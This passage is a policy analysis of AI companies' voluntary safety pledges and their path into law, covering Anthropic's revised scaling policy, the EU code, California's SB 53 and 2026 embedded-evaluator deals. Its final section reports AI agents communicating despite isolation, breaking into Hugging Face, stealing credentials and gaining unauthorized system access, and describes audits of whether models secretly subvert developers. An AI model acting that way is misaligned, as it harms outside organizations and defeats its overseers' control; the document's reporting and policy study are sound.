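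Engadget also linked the change to the Pentagon, because news of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's pressure on Anthropic broke on the day the company announced the change. An unnamed source denied any link, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The dates mostly support the denial. Anthropic's archive shows that the company had set the jailbreak goal for its new Roadmap by 19 February, five days before the announcement, so the rewrite was already under way. Version 3.0 also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for on military use of Anthropic's models, which was the subject of their dispute.

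### A weaker threat of law

Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had hoped governments would treat voluntary policies as a floor for regulation if political will proved strong, and that voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get if it proved weak. A commenter there argued that the original plan depended heavily on the policies turning into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely".

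This resembles the bargain in Segerson and Miceli's model, but a promise to pause fits that model badly. Suppose pausing alone would cost a developer $100 million, because its customers would leave for competitors, while a law that made everyone pause would cost it only $40 million. Even if the law were certain to pass, avoiding it would be worth $40 million at most, so the threat could never justify a promise to pause alone. (These figures are again only illustrative.)

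Legislation probably mattered to Anthropic less as a threat than as a way to avoid pausing alone, because a law would have stopped its rivals too. Once a federal law looked unlikely, Anthropic faced the prospect of pausing by itself for as long as its safeguards took to build. Its choices fit this reading. It expanded its reporting, which California and the EU had begun to require in a similar form, and dropped its promise to pause, which made sense only if other developers were bound by it too.

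### Thresholds that nobody could measure

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be fairly clear lines, but in practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

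Anthropic had just as much trouble with its threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model could, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and the requirement to make that case.

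A sceptic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just before a model reached it, but the old threshold may also have become useless. Anthropic's trouble with the replacement supports the second explanation. It clarified the new threshold in April, revised it again in July, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision covers cases where AI tools do much of the work but overall progress doesn't speed up. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the full rate. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace is no faster than before.

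The difficulty of measuring danger explains the new thresholds better than it explains the missing promise to pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous to be safe, as Anthropic did when it adopted its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic could do this because those safeguards were affordable. A precautionary pause would be far more expensive, and harder to defend to investors and rivals without clear proof of danger. So the difficulty of measurement probably mattered most in combination with the expense of acting on an uncertain result.

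### The argument over version 3.0

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi granted that the company had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but saw the rewrite as the end of an attempt to restrict itself: "The experiment is over." A participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post argued that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

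Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and say why. They preferred the last because they thought using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

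By Anthropic's own account, staff worked faster on safeguards when a launch depended on them, so the promise had an effect before it came due, contrary to what that argument assumes. Williams and Freund themselves point out that breaking such a promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A report in which a company admits a high risk but justifies the release is unlikely to cause the same alarm.

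They also say that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them, which makes its next promise less believable, even on a different subject. They worried too that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Criticism of version 3.0 continued into the autumn of 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed that version among the decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. After version 3.0, Anthropic slowed down twice without a promise that required it to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports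 that it paused some training in the summer of 2026, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

These delays are evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise so that it would never have to stop. They are less useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down too. A rival can plan around a promise it believes, but it learns of a voluntary delay only when Anthropic announces it, and can't know whether another will follow.

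## 2025 to 2026: voluntary terms written into law

While developers were rewriting their policies, lawmakers made some of the same terms legal duties. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. All three build on the frontier safety framework, the document companies had promised in Seoul to publish. They differ most on whether they ever require a developer to stop.

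### From pledge to clause

In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They made reporting mandatory because they found some developers' reporting too inconsistent to protect the public.

The European code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models have to comply with the EU's AI Act, and following the code's safety chapter is one way to show that they do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft of that chapter with what leading companies had already promised or were doing.

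The table compares earlier pledges with SB 53 and the final chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

| Duty | White House and Seoul pledges | EU code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give regulators the full text, and publish a summary where that helps manage risk | Publish one, with redactions for secrets and security |
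| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, but they must be measurable | Describe how the company sets and uses its own |
| Weight security | Guard unreleased weights | Name the attackers to defend against, and meet that goal | Describe the company's security practices |
| Incident reports | No deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
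| Outside testing | Let independent experts test models | Usually give evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | Describe the use of third parties |
| Halting | Don't proceed if risks can't stay below the company's thresholds | Proceed only if risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria | No such duty |

The European code still let each company set its own thresholds, but made this harder to abuse. Thresholds must refer to what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The second requirement resembles Anthropic's original promise to define the next safety level in advance, which the company had dropped four months earlier. The code also suggests time and training compute as triggers for extra tests, both of which Anthropic's first policy used.

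Lawmakers added most of the deadlines for reporting incidents, and the European code and California's law differ on when those deadlines apply. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a signatory of the European code has five days to tell regulators. California counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. California's law does cover models that a company uses only internally, which the White House commitments left out. Large developers have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from those models, normally every three months. Both texts also protect employees who report dangers.

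The code's halting clause resembles the one agreed in Seoul but adds two requirements. Signatories must include a safety margin, in case tests miss some of a model's capabilities, and must give the regulator a detailed justification for going ahead. None of the chapter's ten commitments lets a company lower its safeguards because a rival has done so. A company could try to write such an exception into its own criteria, but would have to defend it to the regulator.

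New York's legislature also wanted to require developers to halt. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York's law is stricter than California's on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

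### Holding a company to its own words

SB 53 gives a voluntary promise legal force in four steps:

1. A large developer writes a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and weight security.
2. It publishes the framework and has to follow it.
3. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of what else it did to carry out the framework.
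4. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, and that the company will hold back any dangerous model until better filters are ready. If the company releases a model without that test, it breaks the law. If it also claims to have done the test, the false statement is another violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

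The company could instead change its framework first. California requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the reasons, and the company doesn't have to wait before releasing the model. It couldn't drop outside assessment from the framework, because that is one of the ten required subjects, but it could probably write that it will decide case by case whether to use outside testers. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, calls it very light-touch and confirms that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

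As a result, two companies can release equally dangerous models without testing them, and only the one that promised a test breaks its framework.

The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies these duties cover, since the duties apply only above $500 million a year. If holding back a model would cost a company $40 million in sales, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to wait, although the publicity of a lawsuit might. Only the attorney general can seek the fine.

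The European code makes it harder to escape a promise by rewriting it. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", explain every update, and send the full text to regulators within five business days. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they have followed their framework and record any failures. A company might therefore breach the code by deleting its promise of outside testing. However, the code defines best practice partly by what developers accept, so the standard could fall if they all weakened their policies.

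### Who accepted the European code

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, since updated) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and France's Mistral. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments was on the list.

IBM and Mistral both missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. If either trains a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, it will now have to write a framework and show it to a regulator.

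xAI accepted only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused the code. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

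Full signatories can answer the Commission by showing that they follow the code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act. xAI can rely on the code for safety but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta must do this for all three areas, and can expect more questions from regulators.

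### Do companies promise less once promises bind?

If the law punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't require them to promise much, they may decide to promise less. Suppose a promise is worth *g* to a company in reputation, the company thinks it has a chance *b* of breaking it, and the fine is *F*. Considering only the fine, it makes the promise when

*g* > *b* × *F*.

A higher fine gives companies a stronger reason to keep their promises but a weaker reason to make them. As an illustration, if a promise is worth $2 million to a company that has a 10% chance of breaking it, a $1 million fine would cost the company $100,000 on average, and it would still make the promise. A $30 million fine would cost $3 million on average, so the company would not make the promise. Setting minimum standards, as the European code does, reduces this problem because companies can no longer avoid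 obligations by promising nothing.

Meta's behaviour fits the theory fairly well. It signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise to halt, and then rejected a code that had a similar safety chapter but was backed by a regulator. However, the code also covers copyright, and xAI's choice shows that a developer can accept the safety terms while objecting to the copyright ones. Because Meta rejected the whole code, its refusal doesn't show which part it disliked most.

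The list of signatories also shrank around the time enforcement began. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September eight had left and one had joined. This is weak evidence of a link to enforcement, because the Commission gives no reasons for the departures and none of the eight was a large company or major developer.

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. Despite the timing, the law may not have prompted the change. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so it may have seen little legal risk in the promise to pause. It had also loosened the policy several times before any such law existed.

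A company may be able to promise less by keeping two documents, with cautious wording in the one it files as its legal framework and more ambitious wording in the one it calls voluntary. California defines a framework broadly enough that the attorney general might argue both documents count, but a company could reasonably hope to avoid that argument.

Anthropic argued the opposite when it supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did, and that without it, developers might face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. This is the assurance game argument, because a law makes each company more confident that its rivals will keep disclosing. SB 53 also serves Anthropic's interests, as the company's later federal proposal would.

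Companies' promises were also often vague before they became binding. Most of the companies that SaferAI graded poorly wrote their frameworks when there was no legal penalty for breaking them. Grading the frameworks again by the same criteria would be the best way to test whether the laws have made them vaguer.

### Outside audits

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in the final amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits would have been the bill's main departure from self-reporting. Without them, the state mostly has to rely on companies and their employees to tell it whether the companies are following their frameworks.

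Illinois has since gone further. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law requires audits from 2028, two years before California's would have started.

Two other California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and SB 813 proposed letting the state authorize private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection in court for certified developers. That protection would give companies a reason to seek certification, but they might look for the most lenient certifier.

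Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, raised a related worry at a panel on 1 December 2026. He said Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using international standards bodies.

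An auditor who only confirms that a developer has followed its framework will have little to check if the framework requires little of the developer. Responsible Care's audits of management systems have the same limitation.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its most contentious provision, which would pre-empt (override) state laws on the same subject for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

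The draft would have added outside audits in return. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called the draft arguably stronger than the state laws, but noted that it depended entirely on private audits after training and gave no agency the power to block a release.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced part of the plan as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as California's, and would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Unlike the state laws, it would let officials stop a model. Under the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the procedure would work like this:

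1. The commerce secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The secretary orders the developer to suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
4. A developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal charges if it does so wilfully.

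This differs from the halting clauses in the Seoul commitments and the European code because an official decides whether the danger is too great, so a company couldn't avoid an order by setting its own thresholds very high.

The bill's original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep state laws where they protect people more than the federal one does (floor pre-emption), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves her version's prospects, but it would still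 need a Republican president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried to hold back such laws without Congress. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which conflicting federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State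 AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law with a milder one before any court ruled on the challenges to it.

The White House stopped a Utah bill through persuasion. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

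### Did the voluntary terms help or limit the law?

Voluntary frameworks made these laws easier to write and pass. Legislators could point to working examples, and companies that had already published a framework could hardly call one impossible. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires documents that the leading companies already produced.

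Once the terms were law in one state, they spread to others. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Utah's bill had the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day deadline, a combination that very likely came from California.

Critics can answer that the voluntary terms also limited what the law would demand. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have banned dangerous releases, but each state's governor blocked the ban. Company frameworks gave those governors a milder model that they could still present as a safety law. SB 53 then had the same weaknesses as the frameworks, such as the lack of independent checks and firm rules on halting.

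But the governors might have rejected the stricter bills even if no company had published a framework, and without the milder laws there would then have been no law at all. Industry groups opposed even SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, and complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error.

Europe is the better evidence that voluntary terms needn't limit the law. Its drafters started from many of the same company practices and produced a code with measurable thresholds, access for outside evaluators and a clause on halting. It helped that a binding Act was already in force, so companies couldn't escape regulation by rejecting the code. California's legislators, by contrast, had to win over a governor who had vetoed their previous bill.

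Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, he now proposes federal safety standards that outsiders would verify, with fines for companies that violate them.

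## July to December 2026: embedded evaluators, the White House Accord and the Paris Call

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the agents ran code on the platform's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

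Other developers had similar problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Some incidents happened during testing by outsiders, so outside testing can create the kind of danger it is supposed to detect. OpenAI described two of these incidents in August. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. In the other, a testing company called Irregular meant to keep the agents offline but misconfigured its environment.

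OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that summer, although no pledge required them to. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days on site over three visits and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. They had little choice, because OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and to read them all in six days, each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day.

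An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and training, would have much more time.

### From "employee-like access" to an external auditor

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were starting to help build their own successors, and that more capable agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do enormous damage. He wanted developers to slow down without stopping. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

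1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and helps assess how models are trained as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to extend this coordination to the rest of the world.

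Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, the only one of the three that a single company can take. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would need government support for legal reasons, but he expected embedded evaluators to make it easier by letting companies verify what their rivals were doing. In the assurance game, such evidence makes a shared pledge easier to keep.

Sam Altman replied the same day. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes him calling evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI "will do the same". Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" without promising to do the same.

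In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Amodei on one way that Anthropic gets rivals to copy its practices. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The companies are competing for reputation among a small group of sought-after researchers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead its rivals.

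Recruitment pressure can't directly explain Altman's post, since nobody could have rejected OpenAI over embedded evaluators within a few hours. He may have expected that pressure. But OpenAI was also under heavy criticism over Hugging Face, and Altman said the company had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so he may have been ready to promise something like this anyway.

Seventeen days later, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The clause doesn't mention employee-like access or set a minimum for what the auditor or evaluator may see.

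The table follows the promise from Amodei's essay to OpenAI's agreements in November.

| Step | Who it covers | What the company promises | When it applies | Who checks | Leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 12 September | Anthropic | "Permanent, employee-level access" for outside evaluators | All the time, including during training | The evaluators | Amodei called the access permanent |
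| Altman, 12 September | OpenAI | To "do the same" | No start date | The evaluators | Not mentioned |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies | To work with an external auditor or evaluator | No dates until December | An outsider that the company chooses | Voluntary, with no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's arrangements, 15 October | Anthropic | Employee-like access for METR, and less for SecureBio and Accenture | Already under way for METR | The three evaluators | Covered by Amodei's promise of permanence, at least for METR |
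| OpenAI's agreements, 16 November | OpenAI | Access to selected models, records and staff | During agreed assessments | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | A first phase; Apollo's part lasts four months |

No company at any step offered evaluators the power to stop it from training or releasing a model, so what evaluators can achieve depends on what they can see and publish.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

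Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
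- The third tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

OpenAI's four agreements differ much more from one another. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of their terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarizes the work each assessor will do.

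| Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-team models and test safeguards | Less access than METR, and weaker publication rights |
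| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Speaks to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Uses models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
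| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the best documented of the four at OpenAI. A team of six will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

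Apollo faces a stricter rule about what it learns from conversations. For example, if an engineer tells the team that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions, but readers might not learn that the monitoring system was off.

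There is a reasonable case for a rule like this, because an employee may be mistaken and a company should be able to correct errors. But insiders are most useful on matters that nobody wrote down, which are the hardest to establish any other way.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Anthropic, and possibly OpenAI, ended up with less control than it wanted.

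### Did OpenAI meet the Accord instead of its own pledge?

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

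Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord, and takes the silence about the pledge as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge. He still welcomes the programme, and hopes OpenAI will use it as a bridge to something stronger.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

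METR's two arrangements allow a fairly direct comparison, because the same organization is working at both companies in the same autumn. At Anthropic it has access like that of the company's own risk teams. At OpenAI it can choose its own priorities, but within one training run and within agreed limits on access and resources. Mother Jones found that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

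It seems clear that OpenAI hasn't yet provided what Altman promised. It's less clear whether OpenAI has broken the promise, since he set no date and the company describes the agreements as a first phase. Anthropic's employee-like access is also incomplete, since METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

The evidence that the Accord caused the shortfall is weaker. OpenAI was already setting conditions on 22 September, a week before anyone signed the Accord, when it published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI might well have offered the same four agreements without the Accord.

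But the Accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to cite. Until 29 September, the obvious standard for judging its plans for outside evaluation was Altman's pledge. Afterwards, OpenAI could point to a document signed by the president, which its programme probably satisfied. Its announcement said that the assessments "also support our commitments" under the Accord. A less demanding agreement can weaken an earlier pledge in this way, even though the pledge still stands.

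### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which worried experts who spoke to Reuters. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company can decline to invite it back, as METR acknowledged about its pilot earlier in the year.

METR had also worked with Anthropic before this project, reviewing several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, asks how independent METR can be, and reports that the embedded team is kept separate from colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects. That should stop information from passing between the projects, but METR still has an interest in staying on good terms with a company that several of its teams depend on for access.

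METR's right to publish is a better answer. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices, and if Anthropic hides something, METR can object publicly without revealing what it is. An evaluator that is too lenient could still choose not to use these rights, but it would have a harder time blaming the company.

The doubts about Accenture concern money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened its customers could hurt its sales.

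Accenture's defenders could say that a large consulting firm depends much less on one client than a small nonprofit would. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers, which should further reduce its reliance on Anthropic. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, so another might catch what Accenture misses, but only if it can see the same things. When Anthropic announced the deal in September, it said embedded specialists would have access comparable to an employee's, but in mid-October only METR had it.

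Goodfire may be better described as a supplier of safety tools than as an independent check, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings. Mowshowitz thinks its agreement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and resolving disputes. These address conflicts of interest among the people doing the work, but not the company's power to choose its assessors.

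### The Accord's four layers

The Accord calls for each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Musk had signed for xAI) and agreed on dates for some of the layers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement.

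| Layer | What the Accord asks for | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
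| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams, receive their reports and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 |

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. The drafters may have borrowed this structure. It is also close to Schuett's earlier recommendation that AI developers set up internal audit functions.

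Financial auditors judge a company's accounts by a shared set of rules, but the Accord provides no equivalent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies agree to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company sets an alarm to sound when an agent tries to enter more than 100 outside systems in an hour. The auditor could confirm that it sounds at 101 and give the company a clean report, even though an agent that broke into 50 systems would do serious harm without setting it off. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness. The minimum standards due in January could help, but the White House calls them "internal", so each company may be free to write its own.

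Companies have to hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, but they don't have to finish an audit by that deadline. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards take effect, so some may have very little to review. Their deadline is also the softest, because companies only have to aim to hold a meeting by then.

Even so, the deadlines will probably change what some companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators by mid-November, so the December deadline requires more of the other four. Deadlines also make failure easier to see. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline without penalty, but outsiders could at least name them.

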